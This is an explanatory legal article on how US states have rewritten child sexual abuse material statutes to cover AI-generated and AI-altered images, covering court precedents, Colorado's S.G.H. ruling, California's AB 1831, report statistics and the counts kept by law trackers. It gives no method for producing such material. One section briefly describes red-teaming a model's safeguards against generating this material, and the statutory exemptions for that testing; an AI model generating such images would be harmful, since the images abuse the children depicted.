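# US state laws against AI-generated child sexual abuse material

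## Why did states need new laws for AI-generated images?

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means sexually explicit images of people under 18. Many American statutes still call it "child pornography", but courts and the US Department of Justice increasingly prefer the newer term because it names the abuse that the images record. The federal government and the states have banned such material for decades, but the older statutes were mostly written for images made by photographing or filming a real child. Since 2023 most states have rewritten their bans to cover images made or altered with generative AI, which is software that produces new pictures, text or sound at a user's request.

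Courts and legislators distinguish three kinds of image, though a viewer may be unable to tell them apart. The first is a photograph or video of the actual abuse of a real child. The second is an image of a real child that has been edited with software or AI to show the child in sexual conduct that did not happen. Courts call these images "morphed", and news reports usually call them deepfakes. The third is a computer-generated image that depicts no actual child, which courts call "virtual".

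Some images do not fit neatly into one category. A composite, for example, may draw on photographs of several real children and resemble none of them. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, argues that the government may outlaw a synthetic image if the AI model that produced it was trained on actual abuse images. This is one scholar's interpretation, and the Supreme Court decisions it relies on all predate AI image generation.

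### What the Supreme Court had decided

The First Amendment protects most speech, including pictures, so a ban on images has to fit an exception. The relevant exceptions are obscenity and CSAM, and the Supreme Court gave a different reason for each. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed the Supreme Court's decisions on both in *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), a case about AI-generated images.

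Sexual material is obscene if it meets the three-part test of *Miller v. California* (1973), which applies whether or not the people depicted are real. The average person, applying contemporary community standards, must find that the work as a whole appeals to prurient interest. The work must show, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that state law specifically defines. It must also, as a whole, lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

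In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court had already held that a state cannot punish the mere possession of obscenity in the privacy of the home. Police had found obscene films in a man's house. Georgia said it was protecting the man's mind from the films, but the Court rejected that justification.

The separate exception for CSAM dates from *New York v. Ferber* (1982). The Court upheld a New York ban on selling sexual films of children and did not require that the films be obscene. It reasoned that making such films harms children, that the permanent record harms them again as it circulates, and that sales give people a motive to make more. An image can therefore have serious value and still be CSAM. Pfefferkorn's example is a journalist's photograph that documents a soldier's abuse of a child in a war zone.

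*Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) applied that reasoning to possession at home. Police had found four photographs of adolescents in the defendant's house, and he relied on *Stanley*. The Court rejected that argument because Ohio was trying to protect the children by destroying the market for such pictures, not to police his thoughts.

In 1996 Congress widened the federal definition of child pornography to any image that "is, or appears to be," of a minor, which included images made without a real child. The Supreme Court struck that language down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The law could not be upheld under *Miller* because it did not require an image to be obscene, or under *Ferber* and *Osborne* because it did not require a real child. The Court wrote that a synthetic image "creates no victims by its production."

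The government had also argued that offenders might use synthetic images to seduce children, and that the images might encourage them to commit abuse. It said that synthetic and real material belonged to one market, and that good fakes would make it hard to prove a picture showed a real child. The Court rejected all of these arguments. It answered the last by saying that the state may not ban protected speech as a means of banning unprotected speech. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but was less sure about that answer. Unger (2025), in *Legal fight against AI-generated child pornography is complicated*, recalls Thomas's warning that the government might one day have a compelling interest in regulating some lawful images if technology began to thwart prosecutions over images of real children.

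The 2002 decision did not settle whether the government could ban altered images of real children. Another part of the 1996 law covered them, but nobody had challenged it. The Court remarked that such images "implicate the interests of real children" and so come closer to *Ferber*. Unger reads the remark as an implicit conclusion that altered images are illegal. That seems too strong, because the Court expressly declined to review the provision, although the remark favours the states.

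### Federal statutes and their limits

The federal child pornography statutes, 18 U.S.C. §§ 2252 and 2252A, cover records of real abuse and altered images of identifiable children. The text of § 2252A also covers images "indistinguishable from" a real minor, wording that Congress adopted in 2003 to replace language the Supreme Court had struck down. Pfefferkorn finds it hard to see a meaningful difference between the old and new wording, and as of early 2024 knew of no court opinion on whether the new wording is constitutional.

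18 U.S.C. § 1466A, also from 2003, provides a more secure legal basis for prosecuting wholly synthetic images. It applies to obscene images of minors and explicitly does not require that the minor exist. Prosecutors have seldom used it. Pfefferkorn counted 138 decisions citing § 1466A by December 2023, compared with 7,475 citing § 2252A, and suspects that the *Miller* test makes obscenity cases harder to bring.

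The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to share, or threaten to share, intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones. The maximum penalty for sharing a deepfake of a minor is three years in prison, according to *Deepfakes and AI-Generated Intimate Images Involving Minors* (Vivek, 2026), a memo from the Colorado legislature's nonpartisan staff. The act also requires online platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. However, it protects only real people and leaves fully synthetic images to § 1466A, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* (2026). It also doesn't cover a person who makes or keeps an image but never shares it or threatens to.

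State prosecutors cannot bring charges under these federal statutes. A district attorney enforces the state's own criminal code, so if the state's definition of CSAM does not cover an image, the local case fails even when federal law clearly covers the same conduct.

### The gap in practice: Colorado

In December 2023, an automated alert about a school email account led Colorado police to the laptop of a 14-year-old student, where they found nude images with the faces of three girls from the student's school. Prosecutors alleged that the student had used AI to alter ordinary photographs of the girls. They brought six counts of sexual exploitation of a child, one per girl for making the images and one per girl for possessing them.

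Every count required "sexually exploitative material". The statute defined this as a photograph, video, print or similar item, "or other mechanically, electronically, chemically, or digitally reproduced visual material", that depicts a child in explicit sexual conduct. The trial judge let the charges stand, relying largely on the legislature's declared purpose of protecting children from sexual exploitation. In October 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court reversed that decision in *In re People of Int. of S.G.H* (2025) and ordered the judge to dismiss the case.

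The court's decision depended on the meaning of "reproduced". The court first held that the images were not photographs because they did not come from a photographic process. It then looked at how the catch-all phrase had entered the statute. Legislators wrote "reproduced" in 1979 and added "digitally" in 1998, when their stated aim was to stop people distributing copies of forbidden images by digital means. Elsewhere in the same section, they used "produced" to mean making an image. The court reasoned that reproduction "implies fidelity to the source", and that these images falsified their sources.

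At oral argument, prosecutors relied on how realistic the images were. The defence lawyer replied that on this view "if it's bad AI, then it's not a crime", according to The Gazette's *Colorado justices decide pre-2025 law did not criminalize AI-generated child porn* (2025). Justice Carlos Samour, who wrote the opinion, observed during the argument that the old law contained nothing about realism.

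All seven justices joined the opinion, but the ruling is narrow. The court did not rule on the student's First Amendment argument or on whether the images showed "explicit sexual conduct." It interpreted only one state's definition, and a state whose statute already said "created" or "altered" might have won on the same facts. The Take It Down Act would not have covered this case even if it had existed in 2023, because the record contained no evidence that the student had shared the images.

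The legislature had already changed the definition by the time of the ruling. The governor signed Senate Bill 25-288 on 2 June 2025, according to Plural Policy's *Intimate Digital Depictions Criminal & Civil Actions* (2025). The act extends "sexually exploitative material" to realistic images that someone has "created, altered, or produced" with a computer, if they show all or part of "an identifiable child" in explicit sexual conduct. Prosecutors argued that these words only clarified what the law had always meant, which would have let them keep the charges. The Colorado Supreme Court disagreed because it presumes that an amendment changes the law, and it found nothing to rebut that presumption. The bill's sponsor had told a Senate committee that the aim was to close a "technological loophole" and bring Colorado in line with 37 other states. California, one of those states, had passed Assembly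 Bill 1831 in September 2024.

Even under the new definition, Colorado does not criminalise wholly synthetic images, according to Vivek. Prosecutors no longer have to establish who the child is, but the child must be recognisable by face or by a distinguishing feature such as a birthmark. The sponsor had also worried about composites that no one could match to a particular child, but the enacted wording does not seem to cover them. A minor who only possesses or exchanges an image that meets the definition, in circumstances set out in a separate section, commits a petty offence or a civil infraction and does not face the exploitation charge.

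### How fast the reports have grown

The usual evidence that the problem is urgent comes from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the nonprofit that runs the CyberTipline, where US companies must report suspected CSAM once they become aware of it. The attorneys general's association cites roughly 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023 and 400,000 in 2025. Both numbers match NCMEC's own. The *2023 CyberTipline Report* gives 4,700 out of 36.2 million reports of all kinds, and the current version of the *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives "more than 400,000" out of 21.3 million.

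NCMEC's initial figure for 2025 was much higher. In March 2026, its *The Work Never Stops* (2026) gave a total of more than 1.5 million AI-related reports. Of these, 1.1 million came from Amazon, which had been scanning public web data before using it to train AI models. The next month, Amazon (2026) told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee in a letter that human reviewers had found 99.6% of its reports to be false alarms. It retracted 1,093,671 reports and confirmed 4,376. The retraction accounts almost exactly for the drop in NCMEC's total.

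Some lawmakers heard the inflated numbers. Vivek's January 2026 memo cited 440,000 reports for the first half of 2025, which is about what NCMEC now counts for the whole year. Techdirt's *Six Months Of 'AI CSAM Crisis' Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* found that the similar half-year figure in the press consisted overwhelmingly of material found in scans of training data, not AI-generated images. Colorado's act did not rely on these half-year figures, because the governor signed it before that period ended.

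Even the corrected total mixes very different things, as the breakdown in NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* makes clear:

| What the 2025 reports concerned | Number |
|---|---|
| CSAM that companies said they had found in AI training data | 12,000+ |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | 7,000+ |
| Users attempting to generate it | 30,000+ |
| Users applying AI tools to an existing CSAM file | 145,000+ |
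| Other uses of AI, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000+ |
| A link to AI, but too little information to say what kind | 200,000+ |

Some of the growth also reflects better reporting. Reports rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024, and Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly* attributes part of the increase to AI companies starting to report and to companies reporting more kinds of conduct. The material NCMEC's own staff have seen is a more reliable measure. Between 2023 and 2025 they labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, and the centre counts more than 275 identified victims. These numbers are far smaller than the headline totals but still large for conduct that some state codes did not clearly forbid.

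The attorneys general's association also writes that more than 182,000 of the 2025 reports were "actionable". NCMEC's online report gives the same number but describes these as reports of offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI-made CSAM, the sum of the second, third and fourth rows of the table. When NCMEC first described Amazon's submissions, it said they lacked "actionable offender or victim-related information". An actionable report in that sense gives police something to pursue. NCMEC formally calls this a "referral", a report with enough information for law enforcement, usually user details, imagery and a possible location. An "informational" report has too little information, or concerns an image that many people have already reported. Neither label means that anyone has proved a crime, or that the conduct took place in the United States, where only 9% of all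 2025 reports originated.

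## What do the new laws prohibit, and must a real child be depicted?

Colorado's prosecutors lost their case over a single word, "reproduced", so the exact wording of the newer statutes matters. Each offence has several elements, and a prosecutor must prove all of them. The defendant must have done a forbidden act, such as making, sharing or possessing an image. Many statutes also name a method, such as "computer-generated" or "digitally altered". The image must depict what the statute describes, and the defendant must have known what it was. Some offences also require the image to be obscene under the *Miller* test. The penalty usually depends on the act, with heavier sentences for distribution than for possession.

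A legislature's main choice is what to require of an image that isn't a photograph of real abuse. It can require that the image show a real, recognisable child, that it be obscene, or only that it look real. Many states combine these requirements, and California's law is an example of how complicated the combination can become.

### California before and after 2024

California's old possession offence, § 311.11 of the Penal Code, applied to material whose production "involves the use of a person under 18" and which showed that person "personally engaging in or simulating" sexual conduct. In *People v. Gerber* (2011), a state appeals court held that a real child must actually have taken part, so altered photographs of real children fell outside the offence. *AB 1831* (2024), a staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports that Assemblymember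 Marc Berman, who wrote Assembly Bill 1831, told colleagues that police had already met people with AI-generated material whom they could not prosecute.

The Assembly passed the bill 71 to 0, according to the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 1831* (2024). Its sponsors included the state's district attorneys and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and Microsoft and Snap supported the bill. The governor signed it and Senator Aisha Wahab's Senate Bill 1381 on 29 September 2024. The two acts amend different sections of the same chapter, and neither could take effect without the other. Both have been in force since 1 January 2025, according to the law firm Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker*.

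*California AB 1831 (Child Pornography Crimes)* (2024) and *California SB 1381* (2024), whose enacted texts are archived in AGORA, add "digitally altered or artificial-intelligence-generated" matter to the lists of media in the chapter they amend. Several offences now also cover a depiction of "what appears to be a person under 18 years of age", but only when the matter is obscene.

| Section | Conduct | Must the prosecutor prove obscenity? | Penalty for a first offence |
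|---|---|---|---|
| § 311.1 | Sharing, or making or possessing with intent to share | Yes | Jail for up to a year, or state prison; fine of up to $10,000 |
| § 311.2(b) | The same, for money | Yes | Two, three or six years in prison; fine of up to $100,000 |
| § 311.2(c) | The same, with an adult; no payment needed | Only for a digital depiction of an apparent minor | Jail for up to a year, or state prison; fine of up to $2,000 |
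| § 311.2(d) | The same, with a minor; no payment needed | Only for a digital depiction of an apparent minor | Felony |
| § 311.3 | Developing, duplicating, printing or exchanging | No | Jail for up to a year; fine of up to $2,000 |
| § 311.11(a)(1) | Possessing material whose production used a child | No | Felony: prison, or jail for up to a year; fine of up to $2,500 |
| § 311.11(a)(2) | Possessing material that shows an apparent minor | Yes | Same as § 311.11(a)(1) |

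Possessing or distributing a wholly synthetic image is fairly clearly a crime if the image is obscene. For possession, the defendant must also know that it is obscene. That probably means knowing what the image shows, not how a court would classify it, because the chapter defines "knowingly" as "being aware of the character of the matter".

Altered images of real children are the harder case. The offence of possessing non-obscene material, § 311.11(a)(1), now mentions digitally altered matter but keeps both phrases the court relied on in *Gerber*. A defendant could still argue that no child was "used" to make the image and that no child "personally" did what it shows. A prosecutor can avoid this argument by charging under § 311.11(a)(2), but then has to prove obscenity.

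Section 311.3, which SB 1381 amended, contains neither phrase and requires no proof of obscenity, but it doesn't cover possession. Its verbs were written for film, and it still exempts employees of a "commercial film developer". A court may have to decide whether a person who generates an image with AI "develops" it. The Colorado case failed over this kind of question.

### The ACLU's objections

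ACLU California Action, a civil liberties group, opposed AB 1831 "unless amended". It argued that the distribution offences in § 311.2, as drafted, would ban non-obscene AI images that neither depicted a real child nor drew on pictures of one, as well as non-obscene material showing adults who merely looked younger than 18.

The Assembly committee limited the phrase "what appears to be" to computer-generated or AI-generated depictions so that it would not cover young-looking adults. Berman replied that the bill prohibited synthetic images only if they were obscene, but the June 2024 version of § 311.2 required only that such an image lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value, which is one part of the three-part test for obscenity. The Senate committee wrote in its analysis that it was "unclear" whether this wording complied with the First Amendment. The enacted section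 instead uses "obscene matter", which the chapter defines by all three parts.

These changes resolved both objections to § 311.2. But the possession offence, § 311.11(a)(2), covers obscene matter that "depicts what appears to be a person under 18", and mentions digital depictions only as an alternative. Its literal wording therefore includes an obscene film of a young-looking adult.

The committee also removed a realism requirement, perhaps unintentionally. Berman's March draft covered AI-generated matter only if it was, or would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be, an actual recording of a real human being. The committee replaced this with a general definition of artificial intelligence, with no condition on how the output looks. The final wording can therefore cover an obscene AI-generated cartoon.

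### The finding about training data

AB 1831 opens with legislative findings, which explain a law but do not create offences. In one, the legislature declares that making CSAM with AI is "inherently harmful to children" because the underlying models were trained on datasets containing thousands of depictions of known victims. Assemblymember Marc Berman repeated the point in his office's *California Criminalizes AI-Enabled Child Sexual Abuse* when the governor signed the bill.

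To support this finding, the Assembly committee cites a 2023 study by the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, which identified 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM in common image-training datasets. Outside organisations later confirmed many of them. The study supports the finding for models trained on those datasets, but not for all models. The committee also notes in its analysis that a model can produce such images without having had any in its training data.

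No offence in either act requires proof of what a model was trained on. The finding matters more for defending the acts' constitutionality, because the state can use it to argue that even a wholly synthetic image has real victims. Pfefferkorn's theory about training data rests on the same idea.

### Three ways to define the image

Some state laws, including Colorado's 2025 act and a 2023 Texas law, require that the material depict an identifiable child. The Texas law covers a child who is "recognizable as an actual person" by face, likeness or a distinguishing feature such as a birthmark, and whose image someone used to create or alter the material, so a chance resemblance is not enough. Maryland's possession statute, § 11-208 of its Criminal Law Article, likewise covers a computer-generated image only if it looks like an actual, identifiable child. This approach stays closest to the reasoning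 of *Ferber*, because there is always a child whom the image can hurt, but it leaves wholly synthetic images unpunished, however realistic they are.

Other states use an appearance standard. Alabama's 2024 act covers "virtually indistinguishable" depictions. The definition, quoted by the National Association of Attorneys General, is met if a "reasonable person would conclude" that the image is of an actual individual under 18. The association also attributes "virtually indistinguishable" to Arkansas, but the Arkansas General Assembly's *House Bill 1877* (2025) uses "indistinguishable" alone. The difference is probably slight, since the Arkansas test is whether an ordinary viewer would conclude that the image shows "an actual child engaged in the conduct depicted". Arkansas expressly excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings.

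The appearance standard is older than generative AI. Orrick's *Missouri* dates that state's provision to 2006 and summarises it as covering an image of a person "indistinguishable from that of a minor". Congress had added "indistinguishable" to the federal definition in 2003. The standard appeals to prosecutors because they don't have to find the child or prove that one exists. It is also the model most open to challenge under *Free Speech Coalition*, because it can punish an image that is neither obscene nor a picture of a real person.

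The remaining model avoids that problem by requiring the material to be obscene, whether or not it depicts a real child. Texas adopted it in 2025, in addition to its identifiable-child law. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 20* makes it a crime to possess, view or promote obscene material that appears to show a child, "regardless of whether" the depiction is of an actual child, a cartoon or an AI image. The law can cover cartoons, which Arkansas leaves out, because the offence depends on obscenity and not on whether anyone could mistake the image for a photograph.

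North Dakota's 2025 act expanded the definition of "minor" to include a computer-generated visual representation of a minor, according to the North Dakota Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Impacts on Children* (2026). Changing one definition is simpler than rewriting each offence, but it makes the constitutional question easier to miss, because the word "minor" seems to need no interpretation.

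### North Carolina combines the models

North Carolina had a similar gap to California's. In *State v. Fletcher* (2017), its courts said that a person did not commit first-degree sexual exploitation of a minor if the child appeared in sexual activity only because of digital manipulation. *Prosecuting the Simulacrum*, Hyde's May 2026 post for the University of North Carolina School of Government, explains how the legislature responded in 2024.

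It widened the definition of "material", which already included drawings, to cover depictions "created, adapted, or modified by technological means, such as algorithms or artificial intelligence". It also extended all three degrees of sexual exploitation to material altered to make it appear that an "identifiable minor" is engaging in sexual activity. The minor must be recognisable as an actual person, but the prosecutor does not have to prove who that person is. Hyde doubts that this will always help, because a prosecutor who does not know who the child is or when the source picture was taken may struggle to show that the person was real and under 18.

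For everything else the legislature created a separate offence, § 14-190.17C, covering obscene material that depicts a minor engaged in sexual activity. The statute expressly does not require the minor to exist. Producing or distributing such material is a Class E felony, and possessing it is a less serious Class H felony. Hyde advises prosecutors who can prove that a child is real to consider charging sexual exploitation instead, which avoids a defence based on *Stanley*.

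The attorneys general's association instead describes North Carolina as having an appearance standard much like Alabama's. However, it cites § 14-202.7, which is not among the exploitation provisions Hyde sets out. Those provisions require either an identifiable child or obscenity, so a realistic appearance alone is not enough.

### Three images under four laws

To see the differences, suppose an adult keeps three images at home and swaps copies with another adult. The first is an ordinary photograph of a real 12-year-old that someone has altered to show sexual conduct, with the child still recognisable. The second is a realistic AI-generated image of a child who does not exist. The third is a hand-drawn cartoon of an invented child. All three show conduct that the statutes prohibit, and the adult knows what they show.

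| State | Altered photograph | Realistic synthetic image | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Exchange covered; possession covered if obscene, otherwise doubtful | Covered only if obscene | Covered only if obscene |
| Maryland (§ 11-208, possession) | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Alabama | Covered if it passes for real | Covered if it passes for real | Not covered |
| North Carolina | Covered | Covered only if obscene | Covered only if obscene |

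Only Alabama's wording covers synthetic images without proof of obscenity. California and North Carolina apply the same obscenity test to synthetic images as to cartoons, although a jury might well react to them differently. The California Assembly committee expected that realistic deepfakes would "likely be considered" obscene. If that is right, the obscenity requirement will seldom protect a defendant who had a photorealistic image, and will matter mostly for drawings and for work with some claim to artistic value. But prosecutors' reluctance to use the federal obscenity statute suggests that they are less confident than the committee about how juries would decide.

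The quality of the image also matters. A clumsy alteration of a real child's photograph could fall outside Alabama's standard because no reasonable person would think it was real, even if the child's classmates would recognise the face. A law based on whether the child is recognisable is better suited to such cases.

### Laws aimed at the models

Texas and Wyoming have also created offences that a person can commit before any prohibited image exists.

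In Texas, SB 20 made it a crime to use an image of an actual child "with the intent to train an artificial intelligence model" to produce child pornography. The image can be innocent, such as a school portrait. The crime depends on intent, so the model need not work or ever produce anything. The law does not apply to developers without that intent, even if their datasets contain many photographs of children. It also does not cover the problem described in California's finding, where developers unintentionally collected abuse images from the web.

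The offence is a state jail felony, or a second-degree felony for someone with two or more earlier convictions for related offences. Both chambers passed the bill with no votes against, and it took effect on 1 September 2025. The attorneys general's association calls Texas the first state to regulate training data in this way.

The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 32* (2026), in force since 1 July 2026, makes it a crime to knowingly develop or distribute an AI system "specifically designed" to create, distribute or promote child pornography or "synthetic sexual material", which the act defines as material that realistically depicts the intimate parts of a specific person. The developer or distributor must also intend or know that others will use the system for child pornography. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

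A general-purpose image model does not meet the "specifically designed" test. It is less clear whether the act covers an app built to make fake nude pictures of adults, whose operator knows that some customers upload pictures of children. The definition seems to cover it, since knowledge is enough. But the act exempts a system if the material results "solely" from what users ask for or upload and the developer did not mean to encourage it. Because every such app depends on what users put in, a defendant would argue that knowledge without encouragement is not a crime. The exemption could therefore exclude much of what the offence appears to cover.

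### Exemptions for safety testing

Developers can directly test a model's safeguards against producing CSAM by trying to defeat them, a practice called red teaming or adversarial testing. A successful attempt may create an illegal image, and good motives are generally not a defence to making or possessing one.

Arkansas's 2025 act expressly exempts an "interactive computer service", a federal term for online service providers, when the material results from adversarial testing "conducted in good faith" to prevent, detect or reduce the risk of such material. The testing must take place in a controlled environment and in collaboration with an AI developer. The exemption does not cover testing for "personal or exploitative purposes". The wording suits a large AI company better than an outside researcher, who may not run an online service or have the developer's cooperation.

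None of the other statutes set out above has an equivalent. California exempts "legitimate medical, scientific, or educational activities" from its distribution offences and from § 311.3, which might protect some testers, but the possession offence in § 311.11 has no such exemption, so a tester who kept the results could be at risk. Wyoming exempts bona fide school and university activities from its development offence but does not mention testing by companies. The Texas training offence, in § 43.235 of the Penal Code, has no testing exemption, although a developer who trains a model to refuse such requests would lack the required intent.

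Even in Arkansas the protection is incomplete, because a state legislature cannot waive federal law. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* notes that no federal protection exists for companies or researchers who want to run these tests. A company that followed the Arkansas rules could still face a federal charge for the same image.

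## How many states have these laws, and how have they been used?

Counts of the states with laws against AI-generated CSAM range from 28 to 46, mainly because the organisations that track state laws disagree about whether to include wording that predates the technology. Arkansas, Texas and Wyoming mention AI by name in their statutes, but older wording can also cover AI images.

### Two decades of legislation

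Missouri criminalised computer-generated child pornography in 2006 and Wyoming in 2007, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. In 2021 Wyoming extended its ban to images made without any actual child.

The first laws of the AI era were Louisiana's Senate Bill 175 and Texas's House Bill 2700, both from 2023, according to *Most States Have Enacted Sexual Deepfake Laws* (June 2024), a post by MultiState, a government relations firm that tracks state bills. Louisiana made it a crime to create or possess deepfakes of minors in sexual scenarios, and to distribute nonconsensual deepfakes of children or adults, as Route Fifty's *Deepfake porn* (2024) reports. The Texas act created the state's identifiable-child offence.

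Twelve more states acted in the first half of 2024, bringing MultiState's count to 14. South Dakota was among the earliest. WashU Law's table of state acts, *Explicit Images*, lists new CSAM provisions in force by 1 July in Kentucky, Utah, Georgia, Tennessee and Virginia. By May 2025 the count had reached 26, according to MultiState's *Congress Follows the States in Criminalizing Sexual Deepfakes* (2025). Provisions in Montana, West Virginia, Arkansas, Minnesota and Colorado took effect between May and August, and Texas's obscenity-based law followed in September.

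Yearly totals are available only for broader categories. MultiState counted 14 deepfake laws of all kinds in 2023, including those on political advertising, and 58 in 2024. Its *State Laws on Nonconsensual Explicit Deepfakes* (2026) reports that 29 of the 2024 laws dealt with sexually explicit deepfakes of adults or children. Ryan's *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019* (2026), written for Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, reports that states had enacted 58 deepfake laws of all kinds by late July 2026, slightly fewer than the 64 enacted by the same point in 2025.

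States that added laws in 2026 include New Hampshire, where using AI to create an "intimate visual representation" of a child became a felony on 1 January, according to *How Maine is wading into the regulation of explicit AI-generated images* (Davis, 2026). Maine's law took effect in April, and new provisions in Nebraska and Wyoming took effect on 1 July.

### Why the trackers disagree

Journalists and legislators mostly quote four trackers. Enough Abuse, a child advocacy organisation, has the highest total for CSAM laws alone, and MultiState has the lowest. The attorneys general's association takes its number from Orrick, whose tracker is a monthly summary of AI laws for businesses. Ballotpedia's *Forty-eight States Now Have Laws Addressing Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* (2026) gives an even higher number, but it includes laws that protect only adults.

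| Tracker | Latest total | What puts a state on the list | Does older computer-image wording count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough Abuse | 45 (2026) | A law against "computer or AI-generated CSAM" | Almost certainly |
| MultiState | 28 (January 2026) | A recent act that adds AI-made images to the law on CSAM | Apparently not |
| Orrick, as cited by the attorneys general's association | At least 30 (July 2026) | A CSAM statute amended to cover AI content expressly | Possibly, in Missouri's case |
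| Ballotpedia | 48 (August 2026) | A law since 2019 on sexual deepfakes of adults or children | No |

Enough Abuse's campaign page gives the total without explaining which laws count, but the group's earlier numbers suggest that it includes older laws on computer-generated images. In February 2025 it counted 37 states, and "more than half" of them had acted within the past year, according to Unger. That leaves as many as 18 states with older laws. MultiState knew of only two states that had written AI into their CSAM laws before 2024, so most of the others presumably had computer-image provisions like Missouri's.

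By contrast, Ballotpedia's *15 deepfake bills enacted so far this year* (2026) still listed Missouri in April 2026 as having no deepfake law, even though the state's 2006 provision was in force. Orrick's tracker includes that provision. If the attorneys general's association counted Missouri among its "at least thirty" states, then "expressly" is a loose description, because the statute mentions computers but not AI.

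Counting laws that protect adults changes the totals even more. In September 2025, MultiState's data showed 43 states with sexual deepfake laws, 28 with bans on creating AI-generated CSAM and 22 with both, according to The Maine Monitor's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images are being created in Maine*. If the 43 are the states that protect adults, 49 states had at least one of the two kinds of law. MultiState's total, otherwise the lowest of the trackers, would then be about the same as Ballotpedia's.

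Ballotpedia's own breakdown is harder to trust. Its *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019* counted 18 states with laws on both adults and children in January 2026, and Ballotpedia counted 36 in July. The WashU Law table shows only two CSAM provisions taking effect in 2026, so a change in how Ballotpedia classifies laws seems a likelier explanation for much of the rise than new laws.

The figure of 46 comes from *A court's ruling on AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, a September 2026 local television report by Hayes that gives no source for it. The figure is one more than Enough Abuse's total and is probably based on a similar counting rule.

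About 30 states seem to have rewritten their statutes with AI in mind, and about 45 seem to have wording that a prosecutor could try to use. The count of 45 is a less reliable guide to what would happen in court, since Colorado's old statute also contained the word "digitally" and failed in court.

### Which images the states cover

Unlike these totals, *Legal and Regulatory Frameworks for Addressing AI-Generated CSAM* separates states that ban only altered images of real children from states that also ban wholly synthetic ones. CHILD USA, a child-protection research group, surveyed the statutes of all 50 states up to 31 October 2024 for the study. It did the work for Childlight, a child safety institute, which published the study in April 2025.

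| Coverage in October 2024 | States, roughly from east to west |
|---|---|
| Altered images and realistic synthetic images (15) | New Hampshire, Delaware, Virginia, North Carolina, Florida, Alabama, Tennessee, Kentucky, Michigan, Illinois, Missouri, South Dakota, Montana, Idaho, Alaska |
| Altered images of real children only (14) | Rhode Island, Connecticut, New Jersey, Maryland, Georgia, Mississippi, Wisconsin, Minnesota, Texas, Nebraska, Wyoming, Utah, Washington, Hawaii |
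| Neither (13) | Maine, Massachusetts, Vermont, New York, Pennsylvania, West Virginia, Ohio, Louisiana, Oklahoma, North Dakota, Colorado, Nevada, Oregon |
| Not placed in any group (8) | South Carolina, Indiana, Arkansas, Iowa, Kansas, New Mexico, Arizona, California |

The survey classified Colorado correctly a year before the state's Supreme Court ruled, but other entries are doubtful. It lists Louisiana under "neither" despite the state's 2023 law, perhaps because the legislature put that law in a separate section on deepfakes. It lists Wisconsin among the states that cover only real children, but CHILD USA quotes a Wisconsin provision on obscene images of a child who "may or may not exist". CHILD USA also says that 39 states have statutes broad enough to cover AI-generated CSAM, which together with the 13 makes 52. New York and Oregon seem to be counted in both groups.

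A state on any of these lists may criminalise only some of the conduct involving AI-generated CSAM. CHILD USA found that 32 states punish private possession, 30 punish distribution and at least 25 punish creation. Some of those offences are narrow. In Kansas, for instance, the prosecutor must prove that the defendant possessed the material for a sexual purpose.

### The states without a law

Six of the 13 states in CHILD USA's "neither" group have since changed their statutes. Oklahoma's amendment took effect the day after the survey closed, and Pennsylvania's followed in December 2024. Colorado, North Dakota and West Virginia changed theirs in 2025, and Maine did in 2026. Removing Louisiana as well leaves six states: Massachusetts, Nevada, New York, Ohio, Oregon and Vermont. Nevada, New York and Oregon have some wording on computer-generated or digitally altered images, so a looser count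 might include them among the states with these laws.

Massachusetts, Ohio and Vermont are the states most likely to still lack a law. Hayes counts four states without one, plus Washington, D.C., but does not name them. Enough Abuse names Massachusetts, where a 2024 act punishes people who distribute sexual deepfakes without consent but not those who only make or keep them. Ohio has no sexual deepfake law of any kind, according to Ballotpedia, although legislators introduced a bill in January 2024. The evidence on Vermont is weaker. A December 2025 petition, *Stronger Restrictions on AI-Generated CSAM* (2025), lists it among five states without a law, but the list wrongly includes Colorado and omits Maine, which had no such law at the time.

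### What happened in Maine

In 2025 a man in Maine photographed children at a soccer game and used AI to turn the pictures into sexually explicit images. Police knew who he was but could not charge him, because state law did not prohibit the images. Lieutenant Jason Richards, who runs the state police's computer crimes unit, told The Maine Monitor that his staff had to discard any material "touched by AI". The unit received 700 tips about child sexual exploitation in 2020, expected more than 3,000 in 2025 and could investigate about 14% of tips in a given year.

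Federal law did cover altered images of real children, but Pfefferkorn told the Monitor that federal agencies typically take only the most serious cases and leave most of this work to the states. She called Maine an outlier because most legislatures that had revised their CSAM laws had at least extended them to cover altered images.

Earlier that year, Maine Representative Amy Kuhn had proposed a ban on AI-generated CSAM, but members of the Judiciary Committee feared it was unconstitutional and she agreed to drop it. Legislators instead passed a narrower bill, LD 1944, which added altered images to the state's "revenge porn" law. That law punishes dissemination, so it did not cover people who made such images without sharing them. It also treated an altered image of a child as harassment rather than CSAM.

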